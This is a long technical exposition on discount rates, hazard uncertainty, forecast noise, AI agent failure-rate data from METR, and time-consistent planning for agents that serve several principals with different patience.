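A discount rate that falls with distance can lead an agent to abandon its plans, but an agent whose rate falls because it is uncertain about its hazard will keep them if it learns from its own survival. Suppose the agent thinks its yearly chance of being shut down is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, and it must choose between 100 units in year 20 and 114 units in year 25. Today the options are worth 58.8 and 60.1, so it plans to wait. If it is still running in year 20, it raises the probability of the lower hazard from 50% to 70%. Its chance of lasting five more years is then 89.7%, so the later reward is worth 102.3 and it still prefers to wait. If it went back to even odds in year 20, that chance would be 86.2%, the later reward would be worth 98.3, and it would take the 100 units.

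An agent that has survived to time t updates by dividing every remaining weight by the same number, S(t). This leaves the ratio between any two later weights unchanged, so the agent is time-consistent. Schultheis and colleagues build this division into their value function. The best policy then depends on both the agent's present state and how long it has been running, so a planner has to track elapsed time.

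The same agent would take 100 units today over 114 in five years, but would choose 114 units in year 25 over 100 in year 20. It chooses this way because it knows that a reward still available in year 20 is probably safer than average. When people make such a pair of choices, psychologists often attribute it to a lack of self-control instead.

### When waiting pays

Many rewards, such as an investment or an apprentice's skill, grow while an agent waits. The value of collecting a reward at time τ is R(τ) × G(τ), where R is its size and G is its weight. The percentage growth rate of this product is the growth rate of R minus the discount rate in G. Tannira and Bettencourt use this to derive a rule for many kinds of decision: the agent should wait while the reward's growth rate exceeds the discount rate, and collect the reward when the two rates are equal.

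If the reward's percentage growth rate and the hazard rate are both constant, neither overtakes the other, so the agent should collect either immediately or never. If the reward instead starts at zero and increases by a fixed amount each year, its growth rate after τ years is 1/τ, which falls over time. With a constant hazard of 5% a year, the agent should collect when 1/τ = 0.05, after 20 years.

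Uncertainty about the hazard changes the date considerably. If the agent's belief about the hazard is a gamma distribution with shape 2 and the same initial mean of 5%, the expected hazard falls as the agent survives and equals 1/τ only after 40 years. With shape 1, the expected hazard always stays below 1/τ, so the agent keeps waiting and collects nothing, like Hutter's procrastinating agent, even though it faces a risk of loss at every moment.

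Volatility can also make a growing reward not worth waiting for. Tannira and Bettencourt show that, for a risk-averse agent, a reward with average growth g and volatility σ is equivalent to a certain one growing at g − ησ²/2, where η measures risk aversion. At g = 6%, σ = 20% and η = 2, the equivalent growth is 2%, so an agent facing a hazard of 3% would collect at once. This penalty arises because the agent values each extra unit less the more it has. A measure of welfare already includes that adjustment, so an agent that maximises an expected sum of welfare should not penalise volatility again.

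The expected length of the future also affects how much an agent should explore. In another of their examples, a safe option pays a known amount at every step, while a risky option has a 10% chance of paying 1 unit every time and otherwise pays nothing. The agent learns whether the risky option pays by trying it once. That try is worthwhile only if the safe option pays less than about 0.53 when the hazard is 10% per step, or less than about 0.92 when it is 1%.

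An observer who sees an agent collect a reward early cannot tell whether it fears losing the reward or expects the reward's growth to slow. Reducing the risk of loss would help if the agent fears losing the reward, but would make no difference if it expects slower growth and there was no risk of loss.

### Whether AI agents fail at a constant rate

An AI agent must plan around the hazard of its own mistakes. Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a human would need for the task. Its success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, and each agent would have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. This could happen if long tasks consist of many steps and failing at any one of them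 ruins the attempt.

Ord used data from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR times human experts on software tasks, or estimates how long they would take, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which a fitted curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the agent can work alone. An agent with a 12-hour time horizon may finish a 12-hour task in much less time. The time horizon also isn't a planning horizon, because it doesn't measure how far ahead the agent looks or how much it cares about next year.

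If the hazard is constant, a model should succeed 80% of the time on tasks ln 0.8/ln 0.5 = 0.322 times as long as those on which it succeeds 50% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% and 50% horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. The prediction was much less accurate for the later Claude Opus 4.5. Its 50% horizon on METR's earlier task suite was 4 hours 49 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been about 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27 minutes.

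This error matters when an agent plans a series of shorter tasks. A half-life of 4 hours 49 minutes predicts 94% success on a 27-minute task, but the measured rate is 80%. The chance of completing ten separate tasks of that length would be 52% at the predicted rate and 11% at the measured rate.

A mixture of hazards could produce the gap even if the hazard were constant within every task. Suppose the agent has a half-life of 21 minutes on 30% of tasks and 10 hours on the other 70%. It would succeed on about 80% of 27-minute tasks, because it would already fail many of the harder ones at that length. At 4 hours 49 minutes, it would fail nearly all the harder tasks and complete most of the others, for an overall success rate of 50%. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

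There is good evidence that tasks of similar length differ a lot in difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance of success had been 50% on every task, six independent attempts would have all succeeded or all failed on only about 3% of tasks.

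A hazard that falls during each task could also produce the data. Hamilton (2026) fitted a Weibull curve, which adds a parameter k to the half-life model. The hazard is constant when k is 1, falls as the task goes on when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. The fitted k was below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models, and about 0.37 for humans. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted this as evidence against his own hypothesis.

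He may have given it up too quickly. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a single curve of success against task length cannot establish that hazards fall within tasks. A mixture of constant hazards can exactly reproduce any curve of METR's type whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter as long as its 50% horizon. Opus 4.5's curve meets this condition, with a ratio of 0.09. A mixture of rising hazards can also reproduce the same curve.

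Repeated attempts at the same task help show whether the hazard changes during the task. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a task is as likely as succeeding once at a task of the same kind that is twice as long. This is true for any constant hazard, so it also holds on average across easy and hard tasks, provided that the mix of difficulty doesn't change with length. If the hazard falls during a task, the single task that is as likely to succeed as two attempts is more than twice as long, and if the hazard rises, it is less than twice as long.

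Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no clear sign of a falling hazard for any model. On the older suite, in a comparison of attempts launched at different times, all five most capable models showed a matching length clearly below double. On the newer suite, three out of five did. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten leading models did. These results also depend on attempts being independent. Another possible explanation for a rising hazard is that a task's difficulty for an AI agent increases faster than the time a human needs.

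METR's newer measurements still do not fit the simple half-life model. In January 2026, METR (2026) used a larger task suite and revised Opus 4.5's 50% horizon from 289 to 320 minutes. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. Its figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, whereas a constant hazard would give an 80% horizon of 3 hours 52 minutes.

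Part of this gap comes from how METR fits its curve. Occasional failures on very easy tasks make the curve too shallow, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. When METR changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. Errors in the estimated task lengths have a similar effect. A rough correction for them raised the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon from 0.10 to between 0.17 and 0.20 under four different curves. A constant hazard predicts 0.32. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these adjustments.

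The best way to separate hazards within tasks from differences between tasks is to vary the length of the same task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) does this with generated tasks and reports that success falls geometrically with length, as a constant hazard predicts. How quickly it falls depends on the kind of task almost as much as on the model. Success fell fastest on a cipher task in which one wrong edit spoils every later step. These results support a mixture of roughly constant hazards, at least for artificial tasks of this sort.

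A designer should estimate an agent's failure rate separately for each kind of task, using tasks about as long as those the agent will face. The resulting hazard applies only to the payoff of the task that might fail, not to unrelated later rewards. The hazard also depends on the plan. An agent with a 50% chance of success at each of three stages completes all three 12.5% of the time, but if it can detect a failure and retry each stage once, it completes them 42% of the time.

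### Forecasts that get noisier with distance

Even a benefit that is certain to arrive may be hard to value in advance. Gabaix and Laibson (2022) show in *Myopia and Discounting* that this difficulty alone can make a perfectly patient agent look impatient. They call the resulting behaviour as-if discounting.

In this model, the agent tries to estimate the value u of an event t steps away. Before simulating the event, it knows that the values of events of this type have mean μ and variance σ_u². The simulation then gives it a forecast s = u + ε, where ε is noise with mean zero. The noise accumulates with distance, so its variance is σ_ε² × t.

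A Bayesian agent combines the prior mean and the forecast, and gives each a weight in proportion to its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. The precision of the prior is 1/σ_u², and that of the forecast is 1/(σ_ε²t). The forecast's share of the total weight is therefore

D(t) = σ_u²/(σ_u² + σ_ε²t) = 1/(1 + αt), where α = σ_ε²/σ_u²

and the agent's estimate is μ + D(t)(s − μ). Since the noise averages to zero, the average estimate of an event whose true value is u is

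μ + D(t)(u − μ)

If μ is zero, this is D(t)u, which looks like a discounted reward. The weights are hyperbolic even though the agent cares equally about every step. At α = 0.1, the as-if discount rate starts at 10% per step, falls to 5% at t = 10, and is close to zero in the far future.

When the prior mean is not zero, the average estimates no longer resemble discounted values. Gabaix and Laibson use an example with μ = 1 and α = 0.1. Ten steps ahead, D is one half, so an event with a true value of 3 gets an average estimate of 2. The table compares the average estimates with the true values multiplied by D.

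| True value | Average estimate at t = 10 | Average estimate at t = 90 | True value × D at t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.5 |

Estimates shrink towards the prior mean, not towards zero. An agent therefore undervalues unusually good distant events and overvalues mediocre ones, and a distant disaster can seem fairly ordinary to it. If the agent can choose between a certain 0.7 now and an event worth 0.5 in ten steps, it will, on average, choose to wait. The same noise that makes it undervalue an event worth 3 makes it too patient in this case.

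Multiplying by γ is therefore the wrong correction unless the prior mean is zero. Even then, no single γ works at every distance. A γ of 0.933 gives the correct weight of 50% at 10 steps, but at 100 steps it gives 0.1%, when the correct weight, D, is 9%. If the agent's estimate already combines the forecast with the prior, it needs no further correction for noise. Dividing by D to undo the shrinkage would also be a mistake, because an agent that picks the largest of many raw forecasts will often pick one with a large positive error.

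The size of α depends on how well the agent understands the situation. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment in which monkeys seemed to discount rewards by 10% per second in an abstract computer task, but very little when a foraging task had the same delays. The monkeys presumably cared about the future equally in both tasks. Better information or more time to think should make such an agent act more patiently.

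The hyperbola depends on the assumption that noise grows linearly with how far ahead the agent forecasts. If the error is the same at every distance, the agent shrinks all forecasts equally and shows no as-if discounting by delay. A designer can measure the errors by grouping old forecasts by how far ahead the agent made them and comparing each group with what happened. Choosing the right class of events for the prior is just as important. A planner that uses ordinary years as its prior for a year with a dam failure will keep shrinking its forecasts towards normal.

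### Whether distant effects wash out

If forecasts get less accurate the further ahead an agent looks, it might be able to ignore the far future even when its objective counts every generation equally. According to this argument, the effects of an act eventually stop mattering to the decision, because they fade or because nobody can tell whether they will be good or bad.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney examines the argument in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* with a model much like a hazard rate. An act puts the world into a better state than it would otherwise be in, until an outside event erases the difference. If the event has probability r each year and the better state is worth v a year, the act is worth v/r in total. At r = 1%, that equals 100 years of benefit, and benefits after the first few centuries add little to the total.

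But r is also unknown, so Weitzman's argument applies to it too. Suppose there is a 99% chance that r is 1% a year and a 1% chance that it is 1 in 100,000. The expected total is 99v + 1,000v, so more than nine-tenths of the act's value comes from the unlikely case in which its effects last. Tarsney similarly concludes that maximising expected value tends to favour acts aimed at the far future, but that on some plausible assumptions it does so only because of tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. An agent that refuses to act on such probabilities can neglect the far future without discounting it, though it must justify that attitude to risk.

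Unpredictable effects are a harder problem than fading ones. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves distinguishes two ways of being ignorant about an act's consequences. In one, the act may have large effects, but we have no more reason to expect them from acting than from not acting. For example, helping someone across a road may change the timing of many later events, and so affect which people are born, but a disaster is no more to be expected from helping than from not helping. Greaves argues that these possible effects cancel in expectation. In Gabaix and Laibson's terms, the prior mean for the difference between the two acts is zero, so a very noisy forecast of that difference should shrink to zero.

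Other cases lack this symmetry. A programme that saves children's lives may affect population size, economic growth and political stability, and there are specific reasons to expect each effect to help or to harm later generations. These reasons do not cancel, and an agent may have no justified way to weigh them against each other, a situation Greaves calls complex cluelessness. Setting the total to zero would then be arbitrary, and so would multiplying it by γ^t, which shrinks the unknown effect without making its sign any clearer.

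Mogensen and David Thorstad reply, in *Heuristics for Clueless Agents*, that an agent can still decide rationally by using a simple procedure. Such procedures may simplify or leave out the long-term effects of ordinary decisions, because calculating them would take a lot of effort and might not improve the choice. This defends a way of making decisions without implying that later effects matter less. An agent using such a procedure should be willing to look further ahead when useful evidence becomes available.

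That makes a fixed discount factor a poor way to represent cluelessness. Suppose an agent must decide whether to bury toxic waste in a container that engineers expect to fail in 300 years, above a water supply that people will probably still use. The effect is fairly predictable and clearly bad. At γ = 0.99 a year, the agent would give the harm about 5% of the weight it would give the same harm today, and it would discount a vague guess about fashions in 300 years by the same amount. Extinction is another exception to the washing-out argument, since its effects do not fade. The argument justifies ignoring distant effects only where the agent has checked that it can't predict them, or that they won't last.

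### Counting each risk once

If the agent's model already includes hazards and forecast errors, the objective should not discount for them again. Suppose the model includes a 1% chance per step that the process ends, and the objective also has γ = 0.99. The combined factor is 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, which reduces the effective horizon from 100 steps to about 50. If an engineer also reduces each forecast by 1% per step to be cautious, the horizon falls to about 34 steps.

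Double counting a hazard can be hard to spot. A transition model learned from a robot's full operating records already includes its breakdowns, even if nobody entered a hazard rate. A designer who sets γ from the Stern Review's allowance of 0.1% a year for extinction, and also models extinction at that rate, halves the effective horizon from 1,000 years to 500. A model learned only from completed runs has the opposite problem, because it contains no failures and the agent therefore expects every benefit to arrive.

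A simple check is to replace every reward with 1 unit per step for as long as the process continues, then compute the expected total with all hazards and discounts applied. With a 1% hazard per step and no pure time preference, the total should be 100. A total of 50 is correct only if the agent's objective is meant to include a 1% pure time preference as well as the hazard.

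## Keeping plans stable over time and across principals

A discount rate that falls with delay can make an agent drop its plan even when nothing unexpected has happened. Suppose an agent multiplies a reward t days away by 1/(1 + 0.2t). If it is offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days, it chooses the $110, because it values the two at 14.3 and 15.3. Thirty days later, the same choice is between $100 today and $110 tomorrow, which it now values at 100 and 91.7, so it takes the $100. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) mention in *Time Consistent Discounting* that many people reverse their choice between these two offers.

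An agent is time-consistent if the discount weights it uses earlier and later always lead it to choose the same action in the same situation. Its plan may still depend on what happens. A robot that takes a detour around a blocked corridor can still be time-consistent, as long as it would have planned from the start to take that detour if the corridor were blocked.

### Weights that keep a plan stable

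Let w(k, t) be the weight that an agent at step k gives to a reward at step t. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the agent is time-consistent in every environment exactly when each later list of weights is a rescaled copy of the first:

w(k, t) = α_k × w(1, t) for every t from k onwards

The number α_k can change from one step to the next, but at any given step it must be the same for all future dates. Rescaling this way doesn't change the agent's preferences, because it multiplies the value of every option by the same positive number. Any other change to the weights can reverse a preference. If an agent first weights steps 5 and 6 in the ratio 2 to 1 and later in the ratio 3 to 1, it will at first prefer 2.5 units at step 6 to 1 unit at step 5, and later prefer the 1 unit.

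The theorem extends a result from 1955 by the economist Robert Strotz, who showed that geometric discounting is the only consistent kind if weights depend on nothing but delay. The proof takes a few lines. Let D(n) be the weight on a reward n steps away. At step 1, the agent gives steps 2, 3 and 4 the weights D(1), D(2) and D(3). At step 2, it gives the same three steps the weights D(0), D(1) and D(2). One list must be a multiple of the other, so

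D(1)/D(0) = D(2)/D(1) = D(3)/D(2)

and so on for all later steps. If this common ratio is γ and D(0) is 1, then D(n) = γ^n.

Plans stay stable under discount weights of any shape if each weight is fixed to a calendar date, because the remaining weights keep the same ratios as dates pass. In the opening example, the reversal comes from restarting the count of t, not from the hyperbola itself. If the agent kept counting from the day it first saw the offers, then on day 30 it would still weight the two payments by 1/7 and 1/7.2, and it would still wait for the $110. An agent with an unknown hazard avoids restarting the count when it learns from its own survival. The weights a + (1−a)β^t, for principals who favour people near them in time, are also stable if t runs from a fixed date.

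Small inconsistencies cause limited loss. Lattimore and Hutter show that the agent's loss, measured by its first list of weights, is at most roughly the sum of the changes between successive lists, so rounding errors in γ are not a serious worry. But they also construct a case in which the loss comes close to this bound, so a small shift in the weights at every step can add up over a long run.

### The planner that always waits

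In receding-horizon planning, an agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead, takes one step, and then plans the same number of steps ahead again. If it adds up the rewards within that horizon without discounting them, it gives each a weight of 1 and all later rewards a weight of 0. These weights depend only on delay and are not geometric, so the agent's plans can be inconsistent over time.

Lattimore and Hutter show that a planner can lose all its reward by repeatedly changing its plan. Their task is the one Hutter's procrastinating agent faces, with every reward moved one step earlier, so stopping gives a reward of 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3, and so on. A planner that counts only the present step and the next one compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at step 2, and decides to stop at step 2. At step 2, it compares 2/3 with the 3/4 available at step 3, so it postpones stopping again.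 It does this forever and receives no reward.

Looking further ahead doesn't help, because a planner that looks 1,000 steps ahead always plans to stop at the last of them, and so never stops. If the agent instead ignores all rewards after step 1,000, wherever it is now, it waits until that step and collects a reward of 1,000/1,001.

Discounting again gives the agent a reason to stop, and at γ = 0.9 the best plan is to stop at step 3. A planner that uses the same γ but looks only two steps ahead also finds this plan, because stopping at step 3 yields 3/4, while waiting one more step is worth only 0.9 × 4/5 = 0.72. This success is partly luck, since 81% of the total discount weight lies beyond the planner's horizon. With a horizon of 100 steps, it would depend less on luck because only about 0.003% of the weight would lie beyond it.

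Many game-playing programs plan this way too, searching to a fixed depth, but they don't usually keep delaying like this. Lattimore and Hutter reply that serious failures seem rare in games, presumably because few games reward delay in this way. They did not measure this, but it is plausible because most games end and most programs estimate the value of the positions where the search stops. An agent that runs a business may be more prone to this failure, because it can nearly always put off maintenance or staff training for another week for a small immediate gain.

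### A horizon for an agent with no deadline

The problem is most serious for an agent meant to work in any environment, because its designer can't tailor the horizon to the task. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer can run exactly. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Hutter regards the horizon as the only significant arbitrary choice left in the theory and compares several ways to set it. The table applies these methods, and the constant horizon that Lattimore and Hutter discuss, to the stopping problem above.

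| Weights on future rewards | Time-consistent | When the agent stops | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime of 10 steps | Yes | Step 10 | 0.91 |
| Constant horizon of 10 steps | No | Never | 0 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.9 | Yes | Step 3 | 0.75 |
| Power, 1/t² with t the agent's age | Yes | Step 1 | 0.5 |
| Infinite horizon, no discounting | Yes | Never | 0 |

A fixed lifetime is the right choice if the designer knows how long the agent will run. Usually nobody knows, since people decide how long to keep running an agent based on how well it performs. Geometric discounting doesn't require an end date, but it introduces an arbitrary time scale of 1/(1−γ).

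Power discounting avoids both problems by letting the horizon grow with the agent's age. With weights of 1/t², an agent at step 10 gives a reward ten steps later 25% of the weight of an immediate one, and at step 1,000 it gives such a reward 98%. Hutter finds this appealing because people aged k seldom plan more than about k years ahead. The agent's plans stay consistent as it grows more patient, because each weight is tied to a fixed date. But the young agent is very impatient, which is why it stops at once in the table. If the designer starts the count at 100 instead of 1, the agent stops at step 7 and collects 0.875. The starting age is therefore also an arbitrary time scale.

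For AIXI, Hutter prefers a "universal" discount that weights step k by 2^(−K(k)), where K(k) is the length of the shortest program that prints k. The resulting horizon grows faster than any computable function, which suits a theory of unlimited computation better than a working agent.

An infinite horizon, though the most elegant choice, fails in another of Hutter's examples. An agent that works for √l consecutive days can then take l days of holiday, and only holidays bring reward, at 1 unit a day. With a lifetime of 110 days, the best plan is to work for 10 days and rest for 100. Alternating two days of work with four of rest would bring only about 73 units. The longer the lifetime, the longer the agent should work first, so with an infinite horizon it works forever and earns nothing. Its weights are consistent, since it counts every day equally at all times, but consistency only ensures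 that the agent will carry out its plan, not that the plan is good. Hutter was unsure whether the choice of horizon would prove to be a minor matter, provided it was long enough, or a central problem for planning in general.

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, tested several kinds of discounting in software. AIμ is the version of Hutter's agent that already knows its environment, so its mistakes can't come from ignorance of it. The agent planned by Monte Carlo tree search, which samples many possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones. At each step it could take 4 units, or follow a route that gave nothing for five steps and 1,000 units on the sixth. Over 200 steps, always taking the small reward gave a total of 792 units, while always following the route gave 33,000.

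With geometric discounting, the agent took the small reward at γ = 0.4 and below, followed the route at 0.6 and above, and wavered between the two at 0.5. It never departed from the plan it had made one step earlier. It also kept to its plans with power discounting. It took the small reward for about the first 100 steps, then mixed the two, and finally followed the route every time, for a total of 15,412.

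Hyperbolic discounting made the agent procrastinate at one of the eleven settings that Lamont and colleagues tried. The weight on a reward n steps away was 1/(1 + κn). At κ = 1.8, the agent planned at every step to take the 4 units once more and then set out for the 1,000, but it never set out. All 200 of its actions were inconsistent, and it earned 792 units.

These runs illustrate the theory, but they are poor evidence about when hyperbolic weights cause trouble. In the printed formula, a larger κ means less patience, but the agent became more far-sighted as κ rose. At κ = 1.8, the formula also makes the large reward worth 100 units and a run of small rewards worth less than 10, so the agent should have set out for the large reward at once. The power weights should also have favoured the long route from the first step. Presumably the code used different weights from the printed ones.

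### Agents that foresee their own change of mind

Economists call an inconsistent agent naive if it assumes that it will carry out today's plan, as the planner that always waits does. They call it sophisticated if it predicts its later choices and plans around them.

An example from Lattimore and Hutter shows the difference. At step 1, an agent gives steps 1, 2 and 3 the weights 2, 1 and 2. At step 2, it will give steps 2 and 3 the weights 3 and 1. It can take 4 units at step 1 and finish, or take 1 unit and continue. If it continues, it can take 3 units at step 2 and finish, or 1 unit at step 2 and 3 at step 3.

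Under the first weights, taking 4 units at once is worth 8, the most patient path is worth 2 + 1 + 6 = 9, and continuing but finishing at step 2 is worth 2 + 3 = 5. A naive agent continues, expecting 9. At step 2 its new weights make the immediate 3 units worth 9 and the patient option worth only 6, so it finishes there and ends with 5 by the first weights. A sophisticated agent works backwards from the later choice, sees that continuing will lead to 5, and takes the 8. An agent that could bind itself at step 1 would get 9, so it should be willing to give up as much as 1 unit of this weighted value to do so.

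A sophisticated agent in effect plays a game against its later selves. Lattimore and Hutter prove that, under mild conditions, such a game always has at least one solution in which no self would gain by changing only its own choice, even if the game never ends. But there may be several such solutions. In the stopping problem, the planner with a two-step view waits if it expects to stop at the next step, and stops now if it expects to go on waiting. It could therefore adopt the rule "stop at odd steps" and collect 1/2, or "stop at even steps" and collect 2/3. Both rules are stable, so the agent needs a further principle to choose between them.

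Sophistication is a second-best remedy for this reason, and also because the agent must know exactly what its weights will be at every later step, which is hard if its developers may retrain it. Lattimore and Hutter conclude that it is better to avoid the problem by giving the agent consistent weights.

### Principals who differ in patience

A designer can follow that advice for each principal separately and still build an inconsistent agent. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, give the example of Alice and Bob, who own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can renovate it once. In the year of the renovation, each pays $1 million and earns nothing, and in every later year each earns $6 million. Alice's yearly discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. Their agent must maximise the sum of their discounted payoffs.

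For a principal with discount factor λ, renovating after k years is worth

(3 − 4λ^k + 7λ^(k+1))/(1 − λ)

in millions of dollars. The table gives the results.

| Renovate | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| After 1 year | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| After 2 years | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| After 3 years | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

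Alice wants to renovate at once and Bob doesn't want to renovate at all, but their combined value is highest if they wait two years. Each year of delay loses Alice 2/3 of a million and gains Bob 5/3 of a million, as each of them values it in the year of the decision. Discounted to the start, Alice's loss shrinks by a third each year and Bob's gain by two-thirds. Bob's gain is larger than Alice's loss in the first year, but by the third year it is 0.19 million against a loss of 0.30 million, so delaying further would lower the total.

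If the agent instead recalculates every year and resets Alice's and Bob's weights each time, it always decides to wait two more years, because the hotel is in the same condition as before. It never renovates, and the total is 13.5 instead of 14.11. Both owners discount geometrically and would each be consistent alone, but the sum of their discount functions is not geometric. When both receive the same payment, its joint weight falls by 50% in the first year, 44% in the second and 40% in the third, and the yearly decline approaches Alice's 33%.

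The hotel's agent gets no evidence that would justify this shift towards Alice, unlike an agent that learns about its hazard by surviving. Under the original weights, Alice's income in year 10 counts 1,024 times as much as Bob's, though neither has become more deserving. The agent has to keep these weights to carry out its plan, but Bob could reasonably complain about them in year 10.

The total also depends on how the agent weights the two owners' payoffs. An endless income of $1 million a year is worth 3 to Alice and 1.5 to Bob, so adding their payoffs gives Alice, the more patient owner, more influence. If the designer multiplies each owner's payoff by 1−λ, so that a constant income counts equally for both, the best delay becomes three years. Bahmani and colleagues' method can handle any such weighting, but the designer has to choose one.

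### Why the agent needs a memory

In an ordinary MDP with one discount factor, there is always an optimal policy that is memoryless, meaning it depends only on the present state. In the hotel example, a memoryless agent that doesn't randomize can only renovate at once or never, for a total of 13 or 13.5. Renovating with probability 1/4 each year raises the expected total to 13.67. (Bahmani and colleagues print 1/4 as the probability of waiting, but that would give 13.25.) Only an agent that counts the years can reach 14.11.

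Restricting the agent to memoryless policies also makes the calculation harder. Bahmani and colleagues prove that deciding whether any memoryless policy reaches a given total is NP-hard, even with two principals who receive identical rewards, so no known method can solve all large cases in a reasonable time. In their proof, the agent can reach some states by either a shorter or a longer path. The action that gives the higher total depends on which path the agent took, but a memoryless policy must choose the same action either way. Arranging the paths to avoid such clashes is as hard as solving a standard logic puzzle.

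An agent that can count its steps has an easier task. The algorithm of Bahmani and colleagues first finds the best policy for the most patient principal, using the others' preferences, in order of patience, to break ties. The agent will follow this policy in the long run, when the less patient principals' weights have become negligible. The algorithm then calculates how much each departure from that policy would benefit or harm each principal at each step. Beyond some step no departure raises the total, so the algorithm can start there and work backwards to the present. In the hotel example, the long-run policy is to renovate, and the only worthwhile departures are waiting in the first and second years.

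The method runs in polynomial time provided that no two discount factors are too close together. More exactly, for neighbouring factors λ > μ, 1/(λ/μ − 1) must grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. When two factors are very close, one principal's influence takes a long time to fade relative to the other's. In a small example with factors of 10/19 and 11/21, the agent has to count 762 steps before settling into its long-run policy. With factors of 100/199 and 101/201, it has to count 120,324. Rounding each principal's discount factor to two or three decimal places usually avoids this, and such figures are rarely more precise than that anyway.

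*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows that the need for memory extends beyond the hotel example. Pitis requires that the combined preferences obey the usual rules for expected utility, that they be time-consistent, and that the agent be indifferent between two options whenever every principal is. The first and third requirements together imply that the combined value is a weighted sum, w₁V₁ + w₂V₂, plus a constant.

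Each principal's value today is an immediate reward plus a discount factor (γ₁ for the first principal, γ₂ for the second) times that principal's value tomorrow. Today's agent ranks tomorrow's options with the weights w₁γ₁ and w₂γ₂. Tomorrow's agent will rank them with w₁ and w₂ if it goes back to the original sum. These rankings agree in all cases only if γ₁ = γ₂, so if the principals' discount factors differ, no fixed weighted sum meets all the requirements.

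His solution lets the weights depend on the past by multiplying each principal's weight by that principal's discount factor at every step. The combined reward is then non-Markovian, which means that the same action in the same state can earn a different reward depending on what came before. Adding each principal's current weight to the state restores the Markov property. If the discount factors are constant, it is enough to add the number of elapsed steps instead.

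Pitis illustrates this with a single agent that has two aims. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Working every day is worth 3.00, playing for one day and then working forever is worth 3.20, and playing for two days first is worth 3.18. An agent that resets its weights each day plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. It makes the same choice every day, so it never works, which is worth only 1.00. An agent that carries its weights forward starts the second day with a weight of 0.5 on play and 0.9 on work. Working from then on is worth 2.70 and playing for another day first is worth 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned.

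### Choices for the designer

The simplest solution is to give all the principals one shared rate. The agent then needs no clock, and standard planning methods apply. But the designer overrides some people's preferences, which lowers the total by the original measure. The hotel's agent renovates at once with any shared discount factor above 4/7 and never renovates with one below it, so no shared factor leads to a two-year wait. At 1/2, the average of Alice's and Bob's factors, the total is 13.5. If the rewards measure the welfare of different people at different dates, however, the earlier argument for zero pure time preference provides a shared rate. Alice's and Bob's impatience matters more when each is deciding about their own income.

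If the designer wants to respect the differences, the agent should use weights fixed at a start date and track the time elapsed since then. The same applies to any declining discount rate, including the earlier case of the agent with an unknown hazard. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) point out in *Decoupling Time and Risk* that the weight 1/(1+t) halves over the first step but falls by only 9% between steps 9 and 10.

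In 2019, Fedus and colleagues tried training game-playing agents with hyperbolic weights, using policies that ignored elapsed time. Moghimi and colleagues later made the policy depend on time and report better results, including on Atari games. For an endless task, they suggest following the date-based weights up to a chosen step and then switching to a fixed policy with ordinary geometric discounting, and they prove a limit on the loss this can cause.

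The clock must keep its count through any change to the agent. If a software update resets it, the hotel's agent again plans to wait two years. The designer must also decide how to treat principals who arrive later. A partner who buys into the hotel in year 5 could start with full weight or with the reduced weight that an equally patient founder would have by then. Full weight gives the partner more influence than that founder and can disrupt existing plans.

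The remaining choice is to commit the agent to a plan, for instance by having it sign a contract at the start for building work in year 2. This works even if the agent's discount weights restart, because it can no longer act on them. The commitment should cover a policy rather than a fixed list of actions, so that the agent can still respond if a flood damages the hotel. It must also last long enough to include the renovation, as a three-year commitment does. If the agent recalculates after two years, just before the work begins, it will postpone the renovation again.

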